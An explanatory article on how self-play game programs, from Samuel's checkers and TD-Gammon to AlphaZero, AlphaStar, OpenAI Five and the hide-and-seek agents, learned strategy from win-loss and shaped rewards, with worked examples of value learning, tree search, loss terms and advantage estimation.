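# Complex strategies from simple win-loss rewards in self-play systems

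## Reinforcement learning, self-play and the systems in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical score called the reward. In self-play, the program practises against copies of itself. Between 2016 and 2019, the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI used these methods, sometimes combined with others, to build programs that beat leading human players at Go and the video game Dota 2, and a champion program at chess. These programs are of interest largely because they developed openings, sacrifices and team manoeuvres that nobody had specifically rewarded.

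### The vocabulary, on a tic-tac-toe board

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. For an agent that plays X in tic-tac-toe, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. At each time step, the agent observes the position and chooses a move. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions. For tic-tac-toe, the policy can be a table with one row per position. In the systems discussed below, it is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change during training.

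The *reward* is the number the training process gives the agent at a time step. The obvious choice here is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. This reward is *sparse* because it is zero at nearly every step. Adding a small reward for taking the centre square would make it *shaped*, but the agent might then learn to take the centre at the expense of winning. O's reward is always the negative of X's, so the two sum to zero and the game is *zero-sum*.

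The agent learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, which here is one game. Designers often weaken later rewards by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. A win counts the same whenever it comes if γ = 1, but if γ = 0.9, a win on the fourth step from now counts only 0.9³, or about 0.73, times as much as a win on the next step, so winning sooner gives a higher return.

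Now the difficulty. X wins, and a single +1 arrives after the last move. Which of the earlier moves deserve the credit? This is the problem of *credit assignment*, and one common way to attack it is to learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to be expected from each position. After every move the agent shifts the value of the previous position some way towards the value of the position that followed:

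V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

where α, the step size, sets how far.

In a game of tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, X takes the corner at 1 and O replies at 2. X takes the centre, 5, which threatens 9, and O blocks. X then takes 4, creating a fork, a double threat at 6 and 7. O can block only one, so X wins on the next move. If all values start at 0 and the step size α is one half (much larger than usual, but it keeps the arithmetic simple), the fork position has a value of 0.5 after the game, because it led to a win worth 1. The two earlier positions stay at 0, since at the time they led only to positions worth 0. If the same game happens again, the fork rises to 0.75 and the position before it to 0.25. The third time, the value of the opening corner move rises from 0 to 0.125.

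So the agent learns to steer towards forks, although forks are not part of the reward. It must also make occasional random moves, or it would never find its first fork. With a table, the agent has to learn about forks one position at a time, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. This is especially important in games with more positions than any computer could list.

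The values also depend on who is playing O. The reply at 2 was a mistake. If O answers in the centre instead, the corner opening leads to a draw when both sides play well, and its value falls back towards 0. In *self-play* the opponent is a current or past copy of the learning agent, so O's play improves along with X's. Once X can fork, the reply at 2 starts to lose, so the learner stops playing it as O and has to find a new strategy as X, though in tic-tac-toe there are soon none left to find.

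### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel had a computer learning this way in the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which scored positions by a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program chose 16 at a time and set their weights. For self-play, he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, and Alpha resumed learning from there.

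Samuel's program had no reward in the modern sense. He set its direction through one further term, the piece advantage, which he fixed by hand and did not let the program alter. He pointed out that with the sign of this term reversed, the same program would play "give-away" checkers and learn to get better at giving pieces away. He also ran into the problem that discounting solves. With two kings against one, nearly every move still led to a win eventually, so the program had no reason to prefer a faster win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move of delay.

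The closer ancestor is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes replacing the table of values with a neural network that took a board position and estimated the chances of each possible outcome. During training, the network scored every legal move for the side whose turn it was, and the program played the best one. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, with a weaker correction to earlier estimates. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. The weights started out random, so the early play was random too, and games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people.

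To Tesauro's surprise, the networks learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games, such as hitting exposed enemy pieces and protecting their own, and subtler ideas after some tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, the best network that saw only the raw board roughly matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. Later versions were much better. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

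According to Tesauro's own account, TD-Gammon changed how experts play the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a single piece to a valuable point and hoping the opponent fails to hit it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times with different dice, and splitting the two rearmost pieces did better. A few leading players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and Tesauro wrote that by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

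However, the program behind that change had not learned from wins and losses alone. From version 1.0 on, TD-Gammon also received hand-made features that Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon, and from version 2.0 it looked ahead before moving. Its reward at the end of each game also distinguished an ordinary win from a gammon, a win that counts double. The network without hand-made features is better evidence of what self-play can do unaided, and it reached only a strong intermediate level.

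The learning rule's share of the success is also open to doubt. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, obtained a competitive backgammon network without any reinforcement learning. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero and used simple hill-climbing, keeping changes that did well in play. Backgammon itself may have helped. Tesauro thought the dice mattered a good deal because they lead the learner into varied positions and ensure that even random games end. He expected chess and Go to be harder, and suggested that self-play there would need an added source of randomness.

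### The modern systems

**AlphaGo** (2016), DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. It learned from human games before it played against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play*, experts had thought even grandmaster level was at least ten years away.

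**AlphaGo Zero** (2017) and **AlphaZero** (2017–2018) were trained without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started AlphaZero from random play with only the rules, and trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They added noise to its choice of moves, much as Tesauro had suggested. In 100-game matches at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 games against the shogi program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go by 60 games to 40.

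Results like these are usually given as *Elo* ratings. On the Elo scale, the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw counting one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish in chess, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo, and 91 out of 100 against Elmo in shogi, which corresponds to about 400. Part of the gap between these leads arises because strong chess players draw often, which, as Silver and colleagues noted, makes differences in chess ratings smaller.

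**OpenAI Five** (2018–2019) played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system defeated the reigning world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. Its reward depended on much more than the result of the game. OpenAI tracked the system's progress with *TrueSkill*, a rating system that can handle teams. TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. As with Elo, a given difference in ratings corresponds to an expected win rate.

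**AlphaStar** (2019) was DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight with most of the map hidden. It reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public ranking. Like AlphaGo, it began by imitating human play.

OpenAI's **hide-and-seek agents** (2019) played a game that had no human champion. Two teams, hiders and seekers, moved around a simulated space with boxes and ramps, and notably learned to use these objects as tools. They had no human examples, but their reward depended on who could see whom during the game, so it was much denser than a reward based only on the final result.

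### How strategy can come from a result

Only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from bare game results without human games, so they are the clearest examples of complex strategy arising from a simple reward. A conventional chess program such as Stockfish contains hand-written terms for king safety, pawn structure, trapped pieces and much else, developed over decades by people who understood chess. AlphaZero had none of these terms. Its only reward was one of three numbers at the end of each training game, for a win, a draw or a loss, yet it learned to play strategically.

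The tic-tac-toe example suggests part of the explanation for how strategies can come from a win-loss reward. The rules determine which positions can lead to a win, and the opponent determines which of them do in practice. The reward gives only the final result, and the learning procedure has to work backwards from it. This explanation applies much less obviously to Go, where a single result follows hundreds of moves.

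It also helps to distinguish what the reward was based on, what the agent learned to do, and what, if anything, it came to aim at. The tic-tac-toe agent's reward is based on who completed a line, and the agent learned to build forks, but its aim is harder to establish. If someone switched off the learning and then changed the rules so that completing a line lost the game, the agent would keep building forks and losing, because its table would still hold high values for them. One could describe it as an agent that had been after forks all along, or as one that was trying to win and had not found out about the new rule. Its games under the old rules fit both descriptions equally well.

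## What each system was rewarded for

The rewards for these systems are public. AlphaZero earned a reward only for winning, while OpenAI Five also earned rewards for other things. AlphaStar's main reward was for winning, but it also learned from human players. The usual summary omits these differences and says that each program was rewarded only for winning.

### Four things to keep apart

The tic-tac-toe agent had a *bare win-loss reward*, and the term makes two separate claims. One is about content: the number depends on who won and on nothing else. The other is about timing: nothing arrives until the game is over. For a game that ends at step T, the reward r at each step t is

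r(t) = 0 for t < T, and r(T) = +1, 0 or −1

With no discount, the return is simply the result of the game.

A reward's content and timing can vary independently. If the agent earned +1 on every turn when its opponent had no threat, the reward would be simple but frequent. If it instead received one score at the end of the game, combining the result with points for each fork and for holding the centre, the reward would be sparse but complicated.

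Other factors besides the reward can also shape training. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a number called the *loss*. The reward enters into the loss, but designers can add other terms, such as a penalty for choosing moves that human players rarely choose. Such a term can influence behaviour as much as a reward does, even though it isn't part of the agent's score.

Finally, designers build some things in by hand, including the rules of the game, a search procedure, the form in which the network receives the position, and sometimes scripts that make decisions in place of the network. If a script always put the first X in the centre, the agent's good openings would reflect only the programmer's knowledge of tic-tac-toe.

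### The result alone

AlphaZero had the same reward as the tic-tac-toe agent. AlphaGo Zero did too, except that its reward covered only wins and losses. In Go, a win by half a point therefore counted the same as a win by fifty, and in chess, having a queen mattered only if it helped AlphaZero win.

Silver and colleagues give AlphaZero's loss in full. For one position, it is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

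Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of that result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term compares p(a), the probability the network gives to each move a, with π(a), the probability the tree search gives it after looking ahead. This term gets smaller as the network's probabilities get closer to the search's. The last term keeps the weights θ small, a routine precaution in training neural networks, and the constant c sets that term's strength.

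No term refers to human games, captured pieces or good structure. The result comes only once per game, but the second term gives the network something to learn from at every position, so a sparse reward does not have to mean little feedback.

AlphaZero also had more built in by hand than its rules-only reputation might suggest:

- The program had perfect knowledge of the rules. The search used them to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of the game.
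- The designers supplied the tree search itself, which ran 800 simulated continuations for each move during training.
- They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, and added inputs for special rules such as castling and repetition.
- They scaled the random noise in the choice of moves to the typical number of legal moves in each game.
- They cut off chess and shogi games that went on too long and scored them as draws.

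The last item affects the reward directly, since a player who could not turn a winning position into a win in time got 0. Because Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, AlphaGo Zero's designers also turned each training position into eight.

Nearly all of this describes how the game works, not how to play it well. The search is a partial exception, because looking ahead helps in almost any board game. But it contains no advice specific to chess or Go, and the network had to learn which positions were worth reaching.

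### The result plus human games

AlphaGo, the earlier program, had the same kind of reward but first learned from expert games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) combined supervised learning from those games with reinforcement learning from self-play. In the supervised stage, the network was trained to predict the experts' moves, and the loss included no reward. If AlphaGo plays a standard opening, it may therefore have learned it from people.

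AlphaStar took much more from human play, but its reward was as simple as AlphaZero's in content and timing. A StarCraft II player loses the game when they have lost every building. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a reward of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, given at the end of each game without a discount.

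Vinyals and colleagues did not expect the win-loss reward to be enough. They give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, and varying its actions at random is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well. The policy would therefore learn to avoid aircraft. To get around this, the researchers used human games in three ways.

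The first was imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

The second was a penalty for departing from that imitation policy, which stayed in the loss throughout reinforcement learning. It used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

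KL = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

If the imitation policy and the current policy both choose equally between two actions, the divergence is 0. If the current policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). A policy could move away from human habits only if improvements elsewhere in the loss made up for the penalty.

The third was a set of pseudo-rewards for following a strategy taken from a randomly chosen human game. One compared AlphaStar's *build order*, here the first 20 buildings and units it constructed, with the human player's. It used the *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human player built a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core, and AlphaStar built a second gateway in place of the assimilator, the distance is 1. The other compared lists of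 the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. It used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries on which two lists differ. Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25% and had its own value function.

A single loss combined all these signals with an *entropy* term, which favours policies that spread their probability over many actions and so keep exploring. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to AlphaStar's performance.

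A conventional build order in one of AlphaStar's games is weak evidence of emergent strategy, because one of the pseudo-rewards was for using one. The pseudo-rewards did not cover when to attack or how to move units in a battle, but the imitation stage and the penalty affected both. AlphaStar played its ranked online games without a human strategy to follow, but its weights still came from all of this training.

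Some of what AlphaStar's designers built in by hand was a handicap. A monitoring layer limited it to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and it had to move a camera around the map much as a human player does. It used no tree search. To help it learn, the designers let the value function also use what the opponent saw, but only during training.

### A reward with twenty-one entries

Each player in Dota 2 controls a *hero*, and the team that destroys the main building in the enemy base, the *ancient*, wins. Along the way, heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger. At about 20,000 time steps per game, OpenAI considered the result alone too hard to learn from. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team wrote a more detailed reward at the start of the project, based on what its members knew about the game, and changed it little afterwards.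 These are some of its 21 entries:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
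| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The entry for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings in a lot of gold and experience, which have their own entries. OpenAI subtracted 0.6 to keep the total reward for a kill reasonable.

Some of these rewards encourage quite specific behaviour. Losing health reduces a hero's reward more the closer the hero is to death. By OpenAI's formula, going from full health to half reduces it by about 0.56, and going from half to zero reduces it by about 1.44, not counting the penalty for dying. The lane penalty is even more specific. Three paths, or lanes, connect the two bases, and OpenAI noticed that its agents tended to stay together in one of them, giving up the resources in the other two. The team then assigned each hero at random to certain lanes and penalised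 it for leaving them. At 0.15 per second, a minute in the wrong lane subtracts 9, more than the reward for winning. So when heroes spread out across the map, they were doing something the reward explicitly encouraged, even if a later test suggested that the penalty had not been necessary.

OpenAI also adjusted these numbers in three ways. First, it subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. This made the reward zero-sum, with +5 for the winners and −5 for the losers.

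Second, heroes become so powerful late in the game that they earn rewards much faster, and without a correction the learner would concentrate on the late game. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for the result by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. After 30 minutes, the factor is 0.216, and the 6 for a barracks has shrunk to about 1.3.

To see how these rewards compare with winning, suppose that each hero on one team takes in 400 gold a minute for 40 minutes, while the enemy heroes average 360. The lead of 40 gold a minute is worth 40 × 0.006, or 0.24 a minute at first. Adding this up over the game, with the decay, gives

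0.24 × ∫₀⁴⁰ 0.6^(t/10) dt ≈ 0.24 × 17.0 ≈ 4.1

An 11% lead in income thus earns each hero about 4.1, close to the 5 for winning. (The difference between winning and losing is 10.)

Discounting further reduces the weight of winning relative to the other rewards. OpenAI expressed the discount as a *horizon*, the delay at which a reward counts for about 37% of its full value, and lengthened this horizon during training from one minute to 14. Even at 14 minutes, a win 40 minutes away counts for only about 6% of its value. At the start of the game in this example, the 5 for winning contributes about 0.3 to the discounted return, and the gold lead contributes about 1.9. Early in a game, then, most of the return the agent was learning to maximise came from something other than the result. It could still learn to win from this reward, because gold and towers usually lead to victory.

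The third adjustment, which OpenAI called *team spirit*, decides how far heroes share their rewards. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Say one hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6, and its four teammates collect nothing, so that the average is 0.12. With τ = 0, the hero keeps the whole 0.6. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.456 and each teammate 0.036. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12, and it makes no difference to the reward which of them picks up the gold. OpenAI started at 0.3, so that each hero got clear feedback on its own actions while it was learning to fight, and later raised τ to 1. This gave the heroes a direct incentive to cooperate, although the formula does not tell them how.

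OpenAI's stated aim was to win, and it added the other entries to make credit assignment easier. It modelled them loosely on a kind of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but acknowledged that the proof does not cover this reward. While debugging, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it play better, with a win rate of about 55% against the unaltered version. OpenAI believes training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the win rate rose. This is one incident, and OpenAI could not say why zero worked so well, but it suggests that the reward did not fully match winning, as one would expect when a system maximises a stand-in.

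The loss had no imitation term. Besides the reward, it included an entropy bonus, which OpenAI reduced over time, and a term with a very small weight for predicting the winner. On the other hand, OpenAI Five had more decisions scripted by hand than any of the other systems:

- **Abilities:** a fixed schedule determined which of a hero's abilities to improve at each level.
- **Purchases:** a script bought items in a fixed order for each hero and kept up a stock of consumable ones.
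- **Inventory:** a rule kept roughly the most valuable items ready for use.
- **Courier:** a script controlled the unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

A separate program chose the heroes before each game by comparing the network's estimated chances of winning with different line-ups. OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. In training, it varied the purchases at random by adding items that people usually buy for each hero. This was its only use of data from human games. OpenAI Five's purchases are therefore not evidence of what it learned, though it did learn to move and fight on its own.

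### A simple reward at every step

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. Each hider received +1 at a time step if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area received −10. None of these rewards depended directly on boxes, ramps or shelters.

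An episode lasted 240 steps and ended without a declared winner. The seekers could not move for the first 96 steps (40%), which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither side earned any reward during that time. If the hiders stayed out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 steps and a seeker saw one of them in the other 44, each hider's rewards added up to 56 and each seeker's to −56.

This reward is about as simple as AlphaZero's, but it is not sparse, because it is never zero after the preparation phase. A hider that steps into view loses reward at that step. Credit assignment is still a problem, because hiders have to build a shelter during the preparation phase, when they earn nothing, and they benefit from it only after the seekers start to move.

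Baker and colleagues used no human games and did not reward the agents for using tools, but they designed a world in which tools were useful. They put movable boxes and ramps in it and gave the agents actions for grabbing objects and locking them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They varied the walls, objects and team sizes between episodes. During training, the value function had access to the full state of the world, including what the agents could not see.

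### Simple, sparse and outcome-only

The table below sets the systems side by side.

| System | What the reward referred to | When it arrived | Other influences on training | Built in by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Result of the game | At the end | Imitation of expert games before self-play | Rules, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Result (win or loss) | At the end | Moves found by its own search | Rules, tree search, board symmetries |
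| AlphaZero | Result (+1, 0 or −1) | At the end | Moves found by its own search | Rules, tree search, limit on game length |
| AlphaStar | Result, plus similarity to a human build order and unit list | Result at the end; each pseudo-reward active with 25% probability | Imitation of human games, penalty for departing from it, entropy term | Camera interface, limit on actions |
| OpenAI Five | Result, plus 20 other entries | Throughout the game | Entropy bonus, small term for predicting the winner | Scripts for abilities, items and courier; hero selection program |
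| Hide-and-seek agents | Whether a seeker could see a hider; leaving the area | Every step after the preparation phase | No human games | Tools, actions for grabbing and locking |

"Simple", "sparse" and "outcome-only" describe different properties of a reward, though people often use them interchangeably. A reward is simple if it refers to few things, sparse if it is given rarely, and outcome-only if it depends only on who won. The hide-and-seek reward is simple but neither sparse nor outcome-only, and OpenAI Five's reward is none of the three. The rewards AlphaGo and AlphaStar received for a game's result have all three properties, but both programs also learned from human games, and AlphaStar had pseudo-rewards as well.

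Of these systems, only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have all three properties and used no human data. OpenAI also trained a small Dota 2 agent on wins and losses alone, but it played at a much lower level than OpenAI Five.

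## How one result per game can train thousands of decisions

A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves by the two players together, and AlphaZero had to assign credit for all of them from a single result. In Dota 2, credit has to be assigned across about 20,000 decisions by each hero. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero addressed this problem by searching ahead through the game and learning from what they found. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents did not search, and relied on a learned value function to work out which actions had helped.

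### From a position to a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v. In chess, the list has 4,672 entries, which cover every kind of move from every square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. A value of 0.2 could mean that this player should win 40% of such games, draw 40% and lose 20%.

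AlphaZero runs a tree search from the current position, called the root, before choosing a move, instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the root, choosing for both sides, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the line, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. If the line ends in checkmate, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

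The search can't examine every line of play, because a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and four moves by each side already make more than two trillion lines. Plaat recalls that researchers of his generation learned methods that tried every move, because a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. But a search that deliberately skipped moves, first published in 2006, worked much better in Go.

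Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's rule for choosing lines in words: at each position, the search favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. A standard formula with these properties gives each move a the score

Q(a) + k × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

and the search follows the move with the highest score. Q(a) is the average value of the move so far, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from this position, and k is a constant. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for exploring. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and slowly grows while the search tries others.

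After the 800 simulations of a training search, AlphaZero turned the visit counts for the moves at the root into probabilities, π. If 600 simulations began with a certain move, π for that move was 0.75. AlphaZero picked moves at random using these probabilities in training games, but played the most visited move in matches.

### A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.9999 and B a probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. (AlphaGo reportedly gave about the same probability to a human playing move 37, its best-known move against Lee Sedol.) For illustration, k is 1 and an untried move has a value of 0, though AlphaZero's own settings may differ.

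As long as the search hasn't tried B, its score is 0.0001 × √N, which keeps growing, but slowly. How long B has to wait depends on how good A looks:

| Average value of A | Simulations before the search tries B |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | about 370 |
| 0 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million |

A training search of 800 simulations tries B only if A is at least slightly disappointing. In its matches, however, AlphaZero had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, so a million simulations would have taken less than 15 seconds.

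Suppose A has a value of 0 and the search first tries B after about 10,000 simulations. The network gives the resulting position a value of 0.6 for the player who just moved. B's score rises to about 0.6 while A's is about 0.01, so the next simulation tries B again. If the opponent has a strong reply, further simulations will probably find it, B's average will fall, and the search will return to A. If B's average stays high, nearly all the remaining simulations go to B. By the end of the minute, B has more than 99% of the visits and AlphaZero plays it.

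During training, AlphaZero mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, which could lead the search to try such a move sooner. If the noise raised B's probability from 0.0001 to 0.05, the search would try B after about 20 simulations. With a value of 0.6, B would then receive about 755 of the 800 visits, so π for B would be about 0.94.

### What the network learns from the search

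For each position in a game, the program stores π and, once the game is over, the result z. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss given in the previous section. In the example with the noise, the middle term of that loss, −Σ π(a) log p(a), is

−(0.06 × log 0.9999 + 0.94 × log 0.0001) ≈ 8.7

If the network's probabilities matched π, this term would be only about 0.23. Training changes the weights in small steps, so the network won't match π right away. But the next time B comes up, or a similar move in a similar position, the move starts with a higher probability, and the search has more simulations left to explore what follows.

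The network learns this regardless of who wins. If AlphaZero played B, blundered twenty moves later and lost, the network would still learn to give B a higher probability.

The search's probabilities are usually a better guide than the network's first guess because the search uses the rules to reach positions several moves later, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge. The search also averages many estimates, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out in these averages. They contrast this with a conventional chess search, which assumes the best play by both sides and so carries the largest errors back to its evaluation of the current position. In their tests, AlphaZero played better with the same network when it had more time per move, which supports the claim that searching helps.

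The results matter because they correct the value estimate v. If v were wrong, the search would train the network to prefer the wrong moves. The term (z − v)² pushes v toward the game's result, z. This correction is rough because every position in a game gets the same z, including good positions that came before a blunder. Over many games, though, the v that minimizes this squared error is the average result. If positions of a certain kind led to wins in 60% of games, draws in 20% and losses in 20%, the best v is 0.4, and an occasional blunder makes little difference.

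At the start of training, the weights are random, so v is meaningless and the only reliable values in a search come from lines that finish the game. The network should therefore learn first about positions close to checkmate. Searches from earlier positions can then use its values for those positions, much as value spread backwards from the fork in tic-tac-toe.

Older chess programs also suggest that learning from a search helps. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, which learned to predict the final result and some features of the position two moves later. It won 13% of its games against another program, GnuChess. Meep, which learned through self-play by adjusting its evaluation of every position in its search, beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. This is weak evidence because the two programs faced different opponents and differed in many other ways.

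### Counting the information

A result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and only if a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, so the results together carried at most

44,000,000 × 1.58 ≈ 70 million bits

or roughly 9 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. In Go, where it played 21 million games with two possible results, the limit is about 2.6 megabytes.

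AlphaZero's chess network trained on much more than one result per game. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, which is 65 for every game. Each position came with the game's result and the move probabilities from a search. Picking one of 35 legal moves takes about 5.1 bits of information, so the searches in an 80-move game could supply up to about 410 bits, some 260 times as much as the result. AlphaZero ran roughly 2.8 trillion simulations during its chess training to produce these probabilities.

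This extra information came from the rules, from simulated play and from the network's own estimates. Simulated play works out some of the consequences of the rules, and the network's estimates carry over what it learned from earlier games. AlphaZero also generated the results itself, by playing both sides and scoring the games by the rules. In principle, a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero's training did a small but useful part of that calculation and stored it in the network's weights. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests how much look-ahead the stored knowledge could replace.

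The 9-megabyte limit would therefore apply to a learner that received only game results. AlphaZero also had the rules and a lot of computing time.

### Learning without search

To look ahead, a program has to work out what would follow from each action. That is difficult in Dota 2 and StarCraft II because much of the map is hidden and there are far more actions to consider. In its games against Team OG, OpenAI Five chose from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, depending on the hero.

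OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents instead chose actions directly from their policies. The two OpenAI systems learned by a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely if they turned out well and less likely if they turned out badly. Baker and colleagues give the direction in which to change the weights as the average, over many steps, of

Â × ∇ log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, and ∇ log p(a) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Â is an estimate of how good the action was. If Â is negative, the weights move the other way and the action becomes less likely.

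The obvious choice for Â is the return, for instance +1 for every action in a game that the agent won. This works on average but is very noisy. Suppose a team is well ahead, with an expected return of 0.8. One hero makes a mistake that lowers this to 0.5, and the team wins anyway. If Â is the return, training makes the mistake more likely.

The *advantage* avoids this problem. It is the return to be expected after taking action a in situation s, minus the return to be expected from s in general:

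A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the example, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, so training makes the mistake less likely even though the team won.

The agent has to learn the value function V from experience, and it does so by *bootstrapping*, which means correcting earlier estimates with later ones, as the tic-tac-toe agent did. At each step, the training procedure calculates

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

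which is the reward plus the change in value. Suppose that a game has only a win-loss reward and no discount, and that V is 0 at the start. If the agent wins, the δs for the whole game add up to exactly 1, because every estimate in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value function in effect divides a single result among thousands of steps, and gives most of it to the steps at which the agent's prospects changed most. Some of those changes are due to luck or to other players, so training has to average over many games.

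With bootstrapping, a game's result can affect training on decisions made much earlier. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that OpenAI Five's network also learned to predict the winner, training on segments of about 30 seconds. Nearly all of these segments ended long before the game did. The training target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment, except in the last segment of a game, where it was the actual result. A win first changed the predictions for the last half minute, then those for the half minute before, and so on. In the first game against Team OG, which lasted 38 minutes, the predicted chance of winning dropped after about 5 minutes, when OpenAI Five lost several heroes. By about 18 minutes, after its heroes had killed three opponents in a row, the prediction had risen to 95%.

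### How far back credit reaches

The value function can be wrong, and if Â depended only on the next estimate, it would contain the whole error. If Â included everything that happened until the end of the game, it would contain thousands of events that had nothing to do with the action. Both OpenAI systems used a compromise called *generalized advantage estimation*:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

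δ₀ belongs to the current step, δ₁ to the next one and so on, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later changes come to count for less. Both systems used a λ of 0.95, so a change in value 20 steps later counted about a third as much as an immediate one. In Dota 2, 20 steps take less than three seconds.

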